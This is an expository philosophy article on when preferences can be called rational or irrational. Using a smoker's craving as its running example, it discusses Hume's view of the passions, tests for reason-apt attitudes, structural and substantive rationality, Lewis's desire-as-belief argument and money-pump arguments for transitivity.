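# Rational and irrational preferences: which ones can be judged, and by what tests

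## What is being judged when a preference is called irrational

A preference is an agent's ranking of one thing above another, such as tea above coffee or a week in the mountains above a week at the sea. Preferences are central to decision theory, which studies how agents should choose given what they want and believe. Philosophers have long disagreed about when a preference deserves criticism. Most people would not criticize a taste for vanilla, but many of them would call it unreasonable to want a cigarette now despite the harm to one's health. Since both are simply wants, it is not obvious what, if anything, makes only the second open to criticism.

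A smoker wants a cigarette now and also wants to be healthy at seventy, decades from now. She correctly believes that smoking makes good health at that age less likely. Her two desires and her belief are distinct, and a criticism of one may not apply to the others.

### Preference, desire, value, feeling and choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations because they concern what is valuable, not what is the case. They are subjective because they belong to an agent, so "she prefers X to Y" means something different from "X is better than Y". They are comparative because they rank one item against another, whereas "good" and "is desired" apply to one item at a time. A smoker's craving is a feeling like hunger, not a preference. Her desire for a cigarette and her desire to be healthy at seventy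 are not preferences either, and there is nothing odd about having both. She becomes open to criticism when she ranks them and puts the cigarette now above a better chance of health later.

Her concern for her health is also a value, meaning a lasting concern that gives rise to many particular preferences, such as for the stairs over the lift or for an early night. Fulfilment is the degree to which what she wants or values comes about. For example, she may be fully or only partly healthy at seventy.

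A preference is an attitude, and a choice is at best evidence of it. Some economists have wanted to look no further than the choice. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences in terms of choice and to drop all reference to mental states. On that definition, a smoker who lights a cigarette thereby prefers smoking, and nobody can ask whether she smoked against her own preference. Most economists did not follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though philosophers still argue over whether the economists' concept is the everyday mental one. Some preferences also could not be expressed by any choice, since anyone with a lottery ticket prefers winning to losing but cannot choose between the two.

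Preferences can also be basic, for something for its own sake, or instrumental, for something as a means. In the encyclopedia's example, whether a person prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. If she learns that the wood is too wet to burn, she no longer has a reason to prefer it as fuel. A basic preference can't be challenged in this way. The smoker's preference could be either kind, since she may like the taste, or she may want the cigarette only to steady her before a difficult phone call.

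### Two questions and three verdicts

Saying that a smoker's craving "isn't rational" could mean that it falls short of some standard, or that no such standard applies to it. Only the first is a criticism. Philosophers usually call hunger and itches arational, meaning that the standards don't apply to them, because they aren't based on evidence. The standards do apply to both rational and irrational preferences, which differ in whether they meet them.

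Forcehimes (2025), in *A theory of assessability for reasonableness*, draws the same distinction using the words "reasonable", "unreasonable" and "areasonable". If a brain tumour makes a friend wash her hands, her washing is areasonable, or not open to assessment. If you come to believe, after careful reasoning, that washing helps stop disease from spreading, your belief is open to assessment. It would still be assessable if your reasoning were careless, but it would be less reasonable. On Forcehimes's view, an attitude can be more or less reasonable, but it cannot be partly assessable.

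The first question about an attitude is whether it can be judged rational or irrational at all. If it can, the second is whether it is rational. Philosophers call attitudes that can be judged this way "rationally evaluable" or "judgment-sensitive"; a shorter term is "reason-apt". David Hume's claim that passions cannot be unreasonable means that they are not reason-apt, but people often misread it as saying that all passions are rational. Showing that a craving is arational (not reason-apt) does not defend it or excuse the choice to act on it, which may itself be reason-apt.

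### Two ways to fail

A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, whether or not it moves anyone. Philosophers who think rationality concerns reasons still have to explain why some people seem irrational only because their attitudes do not fit together.

In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) describe Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. Counting gives her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and takes time she could use better. Her reasons do not support the intention, so she fails in substantive rationality, which consists in having the attitudes that one's reasons support. If Talia also knows she cannot finish without keeping a running total, but can't be bothered to keep one, she intends an end without intending what she knows to be the means. That is a failure of structural rationality, or coherence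 among an agent's own attitudes. It is not a failure to respond to a good reason for keeping the total, because the project is pointless and gives her no such reason.

The reasons that matter to substantive rationality are, at least roughly, the ones a person's evidence gives her. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined someone about to drink a glass of petrol that he takes for gin and tonic. Fogal and Worsnip distinguish two versions of the case. In the first, a barman has served the drink on request, and it looks and smells like gin. In the second, the glass stands in a mechanic's garage and reeks of petrol, but the man still believes it is gin. In both versions, the man has reason not to drink given the facts, but drinking makes sense given his beliefs. The versions differ in his evidence, and only the man in the garage seems irrational. Similarly, a smoker with no way of learning that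 tobacco harms her is not irrational for missing that fact, even though it counts heavily against smoking.

John Broome denies that there are two kinds of rationality and accepts only coherence. On his account, a rational person only has to intend to do whatever she believes her reasons require, avoid contradictory beliefs, and meet similar requirements. Fogal and Worsnip offer the man in the garage as a counterexample, since his beliefs and intentions are coherent. Broome has since argued that philosophers invented the substantive sense of "rational" and that ordinary English lacks it. The reply is that Broome uses this sense himself when, in setting up an example, he supposes that a certain false belief is not irrational because good but misleading evidence supports it. People also use it when they call a flat-earther irrational without first checking whether the flat-earther contradicts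 himself.

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, by contrast, hold that rationality consists only in responding to reasons. Fogal and Worsnip object with an example of two brothers. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but after trying several times, he also believes that he himself cannot fly. His evidence supports this last belief, but it conflicts with the other two. Tim shares Tom's first two beliefs and also believes that he himself can fly. Tim seems less rational than Tom in one respect, because more of his beliefs go against the evidence, but more rational in another, because his beliefs are consistent with each other.

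A defender of the reasons-only view could say that Tom's clash is a symptom of his one bad belief, and that Tim is worse off. But this reply has to deny that Tim does anything better than his brother, which is hard to believe. Kiesewetter also argues that coherence could not be something anyone ought to have for its own sake, and the example of the two brothers does not answer that argument. If he is right, a clash among the smoker's attitudes is not a fault in itself, but at most a sign that her reasons fail to support one of them.

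Ralph Wedgwood rejects the distinction because he holds that ignoring one's evidence is itself a kind of incoherence. Fogal and Worsnip think this stretches the word "incoherence" too far. Somebody who in August 2020 was 95 per cent confident that Joe Biden would be president the next year, because she judged her evidence a little stronger than it was, made a mistake, but it would be odd to call her incoherent. Ordinary coherence requirements also let a person revise whichever of the clashing attitudes she likes, whereas the man who smells petrol cannot resolve the clash by revising what he smells.

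Because of this freedom, the smoker can answer a structural complaint by ceasing to care about being healthy at seventy, but a substantive complaint would still apply if she did.

### "Rational" and "reasonable"

Fogal and Worsnip use "reasonable" to mean substantively rational. Lawlor, in *What a Traffic Jam Can Teach You About Morality*, similarly describes being reasonable as seeing what matters in a situation and responding to it. But the word also has a second use, which has more to do with other people.

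W. M. Sibley distinguished being irrational from being unreasonable in a 1953 article, which Xavier (2025) translated into Portuguese in *O racional versus o razoável*. Suppose two people have an equally strong claim to a sum of money, such as a commission on a sale they both helped to make. One of them can keep all of it, and does. We would call him selfish and, especially if the other had protested, unreasonable. Sibley denies that we must also call him irrational, in the sense of foolish or unintelligent, because an egoist who correctly works out what will serve him has made no intellectual mistake.

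In Sibley's sense, a rational person has an informed grasp of his ends, chooses effective means to them, and has the will to act on his decisions. When two ends conflict, he chooses the one he values more after careful reflection. In moral matters, a reasonable person is willing to let other people's interests count in their own right and to justify himself by a principle that everyone involved could appeal to. Sibley thought that no degree of rationality would make someone reasonable, because an egoist's intelligence gives him grounds to act reasonably only when he would otherwise suffer for it. John Rawls later used the distinction in his political philosophy, where citizens have two moral powers, the rational and the reasonable.

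Sibley's account of rationality applies to the smoker more directly than his account of reasonableness does. He considers it irrational to sacrifice one end for another that, once attained, turns out to be worth less to the agent than the first would have been, and he treats regret as a sign that someone has acted against her fundamental preferences. Nobody else has a claim over the smoker's choice, so his sense of "unreasonable" applies to her only if one treats her seventy-year-old self as another party whose interests she ought to respect now.

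Surveys can test whether ordinary speakers distinguish "rational" from "reasonable" as Sibley did. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) asked 239 online workers for three quick words to describe people who behave rationally and three for people who behave reasonably. The answers overlapped a good deal, with thoughtfulness, calmness and intelligence on both lists. But participants mostly associated logic and the suppression of emotion with the rational person, and honesty, kindness and fairness with the reasonable one. In a second survey, of 241 workers, participants expected rational people to search through every option for the best, and reasonable people to settle for an acceptable one.

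The researchers then searched about 5.2 billion words of online news for the hundred nouns that most often follow each word, and had coders who did not know the hypothesis classify them. They also ran economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of $10 to give to an anonymous second player, who must accept. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

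| Measure | "Rational" | "Reasonable" |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns in the news that are abstract or centred on the individual | 33% | 6% |
| Nouns in the news that point to context, such as "precaution" | 4% | 40% |
| Participants who expected such a person to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 190 of 387 | 303 of 387 |
| Average gift in a Dictator Game after recalling such an action | $3.96 | $4.28 |

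Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts showed a similar pattern. More than 600 people in Pakistan also expected a reasonable person to give more than a rational one in the Dictator Game. The gap was clear among street merchants and rural barterers but not statistically significant among bank managers. Participants also distinguished being reasonable from being nice. When one player had cooperated and the other had defected, they thought it more reasonable for the cooperator to defect in the next round than to keep cooperating.

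The distinction looks real, but its size depends on how the question is asked. When online workers saw both words, the choice of word accounted for roughly 10 per cent of the variation in how much they expected a person to give. When each saw only one, this fell to about 3 per cent, so some of the larger effect may come from prompting people to contrast the two. The effect on people's own gifts was small, at 32 cents out of ten dollars. The even split over what a rational person does in a Prisoner's Dilemma fits poorly with the claim of Grossmann and colleagues that laypeople's idea of rationality follows game theory, because game theory recommends defection in a single round.

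The smoker's case concerns the future, but the word counts don't show whether speakers link reasonableness to the future in particular, because the coders' category of "context" included considerations about other times as well as other people. A later preprint, *The reasonable, the rational, and the good*, suggests that the contrast between reasonable and rational extends beyond fairness. In four studies, with 2,130 English-speaking and 697 Chinese participants, people linked rational judgment to well-defined problems with rules, and reasonable judgment to ill-defined ones. How to weigh a cigarette against a distant old age is arguably an ill-defined problem. But surveys of usage can show only what people mean when they call the smoker unreasonable, not whether they are right.

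### The questions to put to the smoker

The first question is whether a smoker's desire for a cigarette can respond to reasons at all or is just a craving. If it can, the next question is whether it rests on a false belief or conflicts with her other preferences. If it does neither, one can still ask whether it is irrational in itself to want a cigarette given what she gives up for it.

Much may then depend on time, because the health she stands to lose is decades away and she may give it less weight for that reason, which is called discounting. Does she discount in a way that lets her keep to her own plans? May she count later pleasures and pains for less merely because they are later? One proposal, which needs separate discussion, would call her preference reasonable if she would give up some fulfilment now for enough fulfilment later, after discounting. The remaining questions are about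 evidence. What could someone who saw only her choices infer about her rationality, and what do experiments on waiting for a larger reward show about the people who wait and those who don't?

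## Which preferences are open to reasons at all

In *What Is Evaluable for Fit?*, Na'aman describes as common the view that standards of rationality apply to beliefs, intentions, actions and (a little more controversially) emotions, but not to bodily states such as hunger or a headache. Wants are hard to place in either group. Some are much like intentions, but Neta, a philosopher whom Na'aman cites, groups craving Doritos with having an itch on the elbow. If Neta is right, a smoker's craving for a cigarette probably belongs with the bodily states too.

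Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell which attitudes are open to reasons and which are not. Four of them apply to wants, and it helps to try each on hunger, a taste for vanilla, a craving for a cigarette, and a student's ambition to become a surgeon.

### Four marks of a reason-apt attitude

An attitude that is open to reasons must be about something, as the student's ambition is about a career. This condition excludes headaches, which aren't about anything, but it excludes little else. A taste for vanilla is about vanilla, and a craving is for a cigarette. Even hunger comes with a desire to eat, which is about food, though the gnawing feeling in the stomach isn't about anything.

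Another mark comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who in the 1950s picked out intentional actions as those about which we can ask "Why?" and want a reason, not just a cause. Na'aman describes a similar test for attitudes. If you dread a meeting, someone can ask your reason for dreading it, but if you are dizzy, you can only tell them what made you dizzy. The student can explain at length her reasons for wanting to be a surgeon. A hungry man who says "I skipped lunch" has given a cause. The smoker might give a cause, such as that her last cigarette was three hours ago, or a reason, such as that a smoke would steady her before a phone call.

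A preference for vanilla is harder to classify, because most people asked to explain it would say "I just like it". Anscombe allowed that someone who acts "for no particular reason" has answered the question "Why?", not rejected it. By that standard, the question applies to a taste for vanilla, and the answer is that there is no reason. But perhaps nothing could count as a reason for liking vanilla, in which case it is hard to see what someone asking "Why?" wants to know.

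A taste can still make an action sensible. Ruth Chang argues that some desires are felt attractions, which can themselves be reasons to act. She imagines a donkey between two identical bales of hay that simply feels like having the one on the left. It would be puzzling if the donkey went right, and Chang infers that the feeling gave it a reason to go left. *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?* (Shaw 2020) explains the puzzle differently. We would be just as puzzled by somebody who believed P, believed that P implies Q, and did not conclude Q. We would suspect tiredness or inattention, without supposing that her state of believing was itself a reason for Q. Whoever is right, the dispute is about reasons for eating the hay or ordering the vanilla, and neither side has given a reason for having the taste.

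The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls an attitude "judgement-sensitive" if, in a rational person, it depends on her judgements about reasons. Beliefs are judgement-sensitive, so someone who learns that a meeting began at half past ten should stop believing that it begins at eleven. Some desires are too. If a student who wants to be a surgeon concludes that the work would make her miserable and that she only ever wanted to please her father, her ambition should weaken. Hunger and tastes in food do not depend on judgements in this way. Nobody expects a dieter's hunger to fade when he judges that he has eaten enough, and a person who decides that chocolate is the more sophisticated flavour makes no mistake by still preferring vanilla.

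Cravings often persist when a smoker judges that she shouldn't smoke, but that isn't enough to class them with hunger. Na'aman points out that a person who sincerely judges a dog to be harmless may still fear it, and that this is a failure of rationality, whereas a headache that outlasts the judgement that it is bad is not. The classification depends on whether an attitude *should* change with the judgement, and we can't tell from a craving's persistence whether it is like the fear or the headache. The mark therefore works best on attitudes we already know how to classify, which is a real weakness.

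The remaining mark is that an attitude can fit or fail to fit its object. Fear fits what is fearsome, admiration fits what is admirable, and desire fits what is desirable. The student's ambition would be unfitting if a surgeon's life were not worth wanting. It is hard to say what vanilla would have to be like for a taste for it to be unfitting.

| Attitude | About something | "Why?" can ask for a reason | Should follow judgement | Can fail to fit |
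|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Taste for vanilla | Yes | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |
| Craving for a cigarette | Yes | Sometimes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Ambition to be a surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A table like this gives each kind of attitude a single verdict, which Na'aman thinks is a mistake. If your heart races because you ran for a bus, it makes no sense to ask whether your heart rate is justified. But your heart might race just as fast because you are camping alone at night and turn round to see a bear standing over you. Na'aman argues that the danger then justifies your racing heart just as it justifies your fear, and that both would be open to criticism if the animal were a mouse. The danger also has to be your reason, not merely a cause. If an unseen bear stepped on a button that projected a hologram of a bear, the real bear would cause your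 heart to race but would not be your reason.

Na'aman concludes that a bodily episode can be open to assessment on one occasion and not on another, depending on whether it is part of an emotion that is itself open to assessment. Defenders of the common view can answer that only the fear is justified, and that we speak loosely when we say the same of the heart's response. But if Na'aman is right, there is no general answer to whether cravings are reason-apt.

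### A bribe to want something

Suppose a stranger offers you a thousand pounds to want a saucer of mud. You would like the money but have no use for the mud. Does the offer give you a reason to want the mud?

Roger Crisp devised a harsher version, in which an evil demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you desire the saucer of mud. Persson argues in *Primary and Secondary Reasons* that the threat gives you a reason to *want to have* the desire, not a reason to desire the mud. He compares it with Pascal's wager, in which the prospect of an eternal reward is supposed to favour believing in God. As Pascal noticed, nobody can simply believe in response to that prospect. One can only want to believe, and then attend mass and hope that belief follows. By contrast, a person can respond directly to evidence that God exists, by coming to believe.

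Persson sees a gap in the comparison, since evidence supports the truth of a belief, but desires are not true or false. He fills it by appealing to practical reasoning. Someone who wants to avoid pain and believes "the demon will hurt me unless I desire mud" can reason their way to wanting to have a desire for mud. No plausible reasoning leads from the same starting point to wanting the mud itself, because the threat has nothing to do with any feature of mud.

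Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen disagree, holding that a reason to want an attitude is also a reason to have it. Persson admits that everyday speech supports their view. In his best argument against them, the demon demands that you desire mud on Friday of next week. You then have a reason today to want to have that desire on Friday, but no reason today to desire mud. It is also unclear what a reason today for Friday's desire could be, since you might have forgotten it by Friday.

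This matters for the marks because a bribe can give someone a reason to be in almost any state. A guest invited to a banquet has a reason to want to arrive hungry, and can skip lunch to do so. If that counted as a reason for hunger, hunger would be reason-apt and the distinction would collapse. The marks therefore have to concern reasons that the attitude itself can respond to directly. If someone offered the smoker money to lose her craving, she would have an excellent reason to buy nicotine patches, but the money would have no bearing on whether a cigarette is worth wanting. The harm that tobacco does is a reason of the right kind, because it is a fact about the thing she wants.

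### Hume's argument about passions

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, denied that any passion could be unreasonable, and he counted desires among the passions. His argument is short:

1. A passion is an "original existence". It is not a copy of anything and represents nothing.
2. To be contrary to truth or reason is to disagree, as a copy, with the thing represented.
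3. So a passion cannot be contrary to truth or reason.

Hume argues that passions cannot be contrary to reason, because when he is angry he no more refers to anything beyond himself than when he is thirsty, sick, or over five feet tall. He allows two exceptions, for passions that rest on a false belief and for actions that use the wrong means, but even then he places the fault in the judgement. He therefore holds that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger, or to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good to one's greater, as the smoker does.

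Hume also argues that reason alone cannot motivate us. Reason discovers causes and effects, but these discoveries don't move us unless we already care about the things they connect. Since only an impulse can resist another impulse, reason alone cannot resist a passion either. When people say that reason has overcome passion, Hume thinks a calm passion, such as a general wish for one's own good, has overcome a violent one. He calls this "strength of mind". He could therefore say that a smoker who gives in lacks strength of mind without calling her irrational.

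Showing that passions are about something is not enough to answer Hume. The quickest reply to the main argument denies its first premise on the ground that anger is about an insult or an injury, but Hume may not have meant to deny that. *The Myth of Original Existence* (2002) points out that he never says passions contain no ideas to supply them with objects. He says that they lack the quality that would make them copies. Mattey, in a commentary on the passage, likewise suggests that only ideas have that quality, because ideas are copies of impressions. A wish for rain can be about rain without representing it as raining, so dry weather doesn't make the wish false. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit. According to Velleman's *The Guise of the Good* (1992), a belief treats a proposition as "patterned after the world", while a desire treats it as a pattern for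 the world to follow.

Philosophers who rely on fit or judgement-sensitivity can grant the first premise and deny the second. They think an attitude can go wrong without being false, and that a fear can be contrary to reason because its object isn't fearsome. Hume would say that such a fear depends on a false belief about danger. But the person who still fears the dog has no false belief about it, and Talia, who can't be bothered to keep the running total her grass-counting needs, has no false belief either. A Humean can reply that the fear is merely a nuisance, like a headache, and that intentions differ from passions. The first reply is hard to accept, because we try to talk people out of fears but not out of headaches.

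A bolder view, called the guise of the good, denies the first premise. It holds that to desire a thing is to see it as good, or to believe that it is good. A desire would then represent something, and could be mistaken in the way Hume thought impossible.

### Wanting as seeing something as good

Velleman illustrates the view's appeal with an example from Donald Davidson. A cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste. If his desire and belief are to lead to his action as premises lead to a conclusion, it does not help to express the desire as "I improve the taste", because nothing interesting follows from that and "sage will improve the taste". "Improving the taste is desirable" works better because, together with the belief, it supports the conclusion that adding sage is desirable. So Davidson treated an evaluation of this sort as the natural expression of the cook's desire.

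In its plainest form, stated by Alex Gregory, the view is that to desire to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, objects with the case of Tom, who loves chocolate and wants a slice of a dry-looking cake with a lavish chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him and tells him that chocolate will now cause him pain and no pleasure. Tom believes her and thinks that the coating now counts against eating the cake, but he still feels inclined to eat it. If his desire were a belief that he had a reason to eat the cake, it should have ended when he stopped believing that he had one.

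The scientist example is meant to close a loophole. An ordinary dieter who wants cake probably thinks there is some reason to eat it, since it would taste nice, but that better reasons outweigh this one. The same is true of many smokers. A craving would therefore be a counterexample to Gregory if it persisted when the smoker judged that there was no reason at all to smoke, but not if the smoker judged only that they shouldn't.

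Gregory considers a similar case, in which a heroin addict wants to inject but believes she has no reason to. He replies that she has a primitive compulsion or drive, not a desire. Shaw thinks it would be special pleading to extend this reply to Tom, who isn't addicted to anything, and notes that some accounts of addiction involve abnormally powerful desires. Extending it would also make Gregory's view true partly by definition, because wants that didn't fit the view wouldn't count as desires.

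Other defenders compare desire to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and a cigarette might likewise still look worth having to someone who knows better. Scanlon similarly holds that a desire that arises without deliberation insistently directs a person's attention towards considerations that seem to count in its favour, even against her settled opinion. This account can handle Tom's case. But Shaw objects that having such a desire requires the concept of a reason, which a small child may lack, and a child's desire for ice cream seems to make choosing ice cream sensible in the same way an adult's does. Velleman makes a related point about the concept of desirability, asking how anyone could teach it to a child except by disciplining desires the child already had.

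Velleman's main objection would apply even if these problems went away. Saying that a desire "regards its object as good" may only describe its direction of fit, meaning that it treats the object as something to be brought about. That doesn't make it an attempt to get anything right. A belief and a fantasy both treat a proposition as true, but only the belief responds to whether it is true, which is why a belief can support other beliefs and a fantasy can't. On Velleman's account, desire differs from wishing and hoping because it responds to whether its object is attainable. One can wish for the impossible, or hope for what already seems to be so, but one cannot desire either. Nothing comparable shows that desire responds to whether its object is good. He concludes that a desire has no more power than a fantasy to justify action from the agent's own point of view, though he accepts that the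 fact of having a desire often gives someone a reason to act. He also wants a theory that allows for people who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk" and who may want something without seeing any value in it.

That argument is persuasive about desires in general, but some desires may still respond to a judgement of value, as the student's ambition seems to.

### Lewis's "Desire as Belief" result

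David Lewis, in *Desire as Belief* (1988), defended the Humean thesis that desire alone moves us, and attacked the opposing view with decision theory. He returned to the argument in 1996. Let C(A) be how confident an agent is that A is true, from 0 to 1, and let V(A) be how much she values A's being true, on the same scale. Write A° (pronounced "A halo") for the proposition that A would be good. As *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) explains, if desire is a belief about what is good, its strength might be expected to equal the strength of the belief:

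V(A) = C(A°)

Lewis's proof combines this equation with the assumption, now known as Invariance, that learning A does not change V(A). Invariance follows from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of A is the average value of the ways A could come true, weighted by how probable each is if A is true. Since the average is already calculated on the assumption that A is true, learning A does not change it.

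Suppose the student has applied for a post in surgical training. Let A be that she gets it. She is 50 per cent confident that she will get the post and 50 per cent confident that getting it would be good, and she treats the two questions as unrelated, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. The equation gives V(A) = 1/2. A trustworthy friend on the committee now lets slip that it is not the case both that she will get the post and that getting it would be good. This removes one combination and leaves three:

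| Combination | At first | After the friend's remark | After she gets the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets it, and it would be good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Doesn't get it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Doesn't get it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |

After the remark, her confidence that the post would be good is 1/3, so the equation sets V(A) at 1/3. Then she learns from a letter that the post is hers. Her confidence that it is good drops to 0, and by the equation so does V(A). But by Invariance the letter cannot change V(A), so V(A) would have to be both 0 and 1/3, which is impossible. Outside trivial cases, an agent who updates her beliefs in the standard way cannot always satisfy both the equation and Invariance.

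One reply is that Lewis's opponents should never have wanted the equation. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes instead that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its *expected goodness*. Goodness can then come in amounts, so a small chance of something wonderful can be worth more than the certainty of something mildly pleasant. Calculating the expectation in Jeffrey's way also removes the paradox from the example. The friend's remark means that the post, if she gets it, will not be good, so its expected goodness falls to 0 at once and stays there when the letter comes. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept his proposal. It may have problems of its own, however, since Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold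 together only in trivial cases.

Others reject Invariance. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* frames the issue as whether a proposition's desirability depends on whether it is true. According to *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, it can, and Lewis's proof rests on a false assumption. That doesn't rescue the original equation, because the same paper also refutes, without assuming Invariance, every version that allows only two levels of goodness. Versions with many levels are consistent with decision theory as long as the content of a claim like "A would be good" is not fixed.

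*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) offers a similar way to avoid the contradiction. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, then A° may not be the same proposition before and after the letter, and it can have two values without contradiction. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) gives a stronger version of Lewis's result and three ways to avoid it. An opponent of Hume can adopt a causal form of decision theory, say that the proof applies only to impossibly ideal agents, or deny that decision theory can express the view at all.

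The result is a good reason to give up the simple view that wanting something is the same as believing it is good. But it gives little support to the idea that wants can't be rational or irrational, because someone can reject Hume's second premise without claiming that desires are beliefs.

### Are wants just feelings?

The same disagreement comes up outside philosophy departments, including on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. *You are not too “irrational” to know your preferences* is a post there by a therapist of thirteen years' experience, who had met many people who doubted their own wants because somebody cleverer had called them irrational. In the main example, Ash wants ice cream, and still wants it after Bryce objects that it is fattening and that the money would do more good spent on malaria nets. The therapist thinks Bryce may criticise Ash's beliefs and plans, but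 that wants can't be wrong because they are felt, not asserted. On this view, wanting a partner to sometimes do the dishes has nothing to do with rationality, but concluding that a partner who won't do them doesn't love you is a belief, and may well be irrational.

One reader replied that feelings and desires are different. A person can feel happy without being happy about anything, but a desire always has an object, as a belief does. The reader added that people can want a thing while wanting not to want it, as procrastinators do, and that desires can contradict each other. The post defended inconsistent preferences on the grounds that a mind has many parts, which needn't agree, but the same defence would excuse inconsistent beliefs.

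The reply is right that desires have objects, but the discussion of Hume showed that having an object isn't enough to make a desire open to reasons. A taste for vanilla has an object too. The post's position is strongest for tastes and much weaker for the career choices it also mentions, since people do reason their way into and out of careers. The post also describes wants as complex forms of *predicted* pain and pleasure, and predictions can be false. The therapist's practical point still holds, because even if Ash's preference were open to criticism, Bryce would have to understand what Ash cares about before offering any.

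Other readers argued about smoking. One suggested that the urge for a cigarette involves a prediction that smoking will be a good thing to do, which the smoker knows is false. Another answered that the urge involves only a prediction that she will feel better in a few minutes, which is often correct, and that her long-term preference involves a prediction that she will regret smoking later, which is also correct. On this view, the two predictions differ only in timescale.

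### The smoker's craving and her wish for health

The word "craving" covers at least two states in the smoker. One is the pang for a cigarette that comes a few hours after her last one. She can say what causes it but can't give a reason for it, and she does not seem to reason badly if it persists after she has decided that smoking would do her no good. The pang is close to hunger, and it is sensible to call it arational. The other state is her desire for a cigarette to steady her before the phone call. She has a reason for this desire, and the desire ought to fade if she learns that nicotine makes her more nervous or that the call has been cancelled. If Na'aman is right, even the pang might be open to assessment when it is part of an emotion such as dread of the call.

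Her wish to be healthy at seventy has all four marks. It is about her future, she can say why she wants it, and her reasons are about what health would be like and what it would let her do. If she came to think she would have nothing to live for at that age, we would expect the wish to weaken. Hume would class the wish as a calm passion and deny that it is any more rational than the pang. But he would then have to treat her reasons for it as mere causes, or as beliefs about the means to something else she happens to want.

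She can also defend or revise her preference for the cigarette over a better chance of health by weighing the benefits of each. The pang may push her towards smoking without being open to reasons itself, but she can still judge, well or badly, how much relief from it is worth.

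## Checking a preference for mistaken beliefs and inconsistency

Hume thought that no preference was irrational in itself, but he admitted that preferences can go wrong in other ways. Several tests build on this by taking a person's basic ends as given and looking for mistakes in her beliefs, her choice of means, and the way her preferences fit together. A smoker could fail these tests even if nobody questioned whether cigarettes are worth wanting.

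### Mistaken beliefs and useless means

Suppose the smoker prefers a "light" brand to her old one because she believes it does less harm to her lungs. It doesn't, and we expect her preference to disappear once she learns this. Hume's own example was a fruit he longs for because he expects it to taste excellent. His longing stops when someone convinces him that it doesn't. His other exception is for choosing the wrong means to an end, as when a man who wants to sleep drinks strong coffee because he thinks it is a sedative. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes Hume as saying that in such cases it is "not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgement".

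Hume seems right about the light cigarettes. Given what the smoker believes, her preference is what it should be. If she ignored a clear warning on the packet, her belief is at fault, and her preference only follows from it.

But a person can also choose bad means without any false belief. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a rule that connects preferences about means with preferences about ends. If you prefer the result of one action to the result of another, and have no preference between the actions themselves, it is irrational to prefer the action whose result you like less. Suppose the smoker wants to be calm for her phone call, knows that a short walk would calm her more than a cigarette, and doesn't otherwise care whether she walks or smokes. If she still prefers to smoke, she has no false belief, but her attitudes are irrational in combination. Changing any one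 of them would remove the fault.

Broome credits this rule to Hume, though Hume described the failure as a mistake about causes and effects, which the smoker has not made. A Humean who thinks the fault lies in a belief could say that she must like smoking for its own sake. That is true of many smokers, but saying it in every case rules out the possibility that someone knowingly prefers the wrong means.

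### Preferences that run in a circle

Broome distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean says that no preference or set of preferences can be irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but says that it is irrational to hold certain sets of them together. The usual example is a set that breaks transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C does not prefer C to A.

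The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Nadia prefers the opera to a jazz concert, the jazz concert to a play, and the play to the opera, each strongly enough that she would pay a dollar to swap. She holds an opera ticket when a trader comes along.

| Swap | She gives up | She gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Opera | Play | $1 |
| Second | Play | Jazz | $2 |
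| Third | Jazz | Opera | $3 |

She ends up with the ticket she started with and is $3 poorer, and she agreed to every step.

Nadia could protect herself by looking ahead. Suppose she knows which offers are coming and that they will stop if she refuses one. She can see that if she held the jazz ticket, she would take the third swap. So when she holds the play ticket, she is choosing between keeping it, having paid $1, and going to the opera, having paid $3. She prefers the play to the opera, so she keeps it. She has paid $1 for a ticket she likes better than her old one, which is not a bad outcome. Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this defence with a longer series of offers, in which the trader comes back after a refusal, and showed that it can keep taking money even from a person who plans ahead.

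Few people will ever meet such a trader, but defenders of the argument think the pump reveals a fault that exists even if no one exploits it. Nadia can ask why one loss of $3 should count for more than three swaps that each gave her something she preferred. The natural answer is that she herself would rather have the opera and the $3 than the opera alone, so the criticism relies only on her own preferences. That is a good answer, but it shows only that her preferences conflict, not which of them she should give up.

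*Rational choice* argues that circular preferences needn't be irrational. It defines preference by choice, so you prefer A to B if you are disposed to take A when B is the only alternative. Your choices are rational if no series of decisions can lead you to an outcome you would have rejected in a straight choice among everything available at the start. This standard is meant to motivate the people who fail it, because they can see that their own choices are keeping them from what they would choose from all the options.

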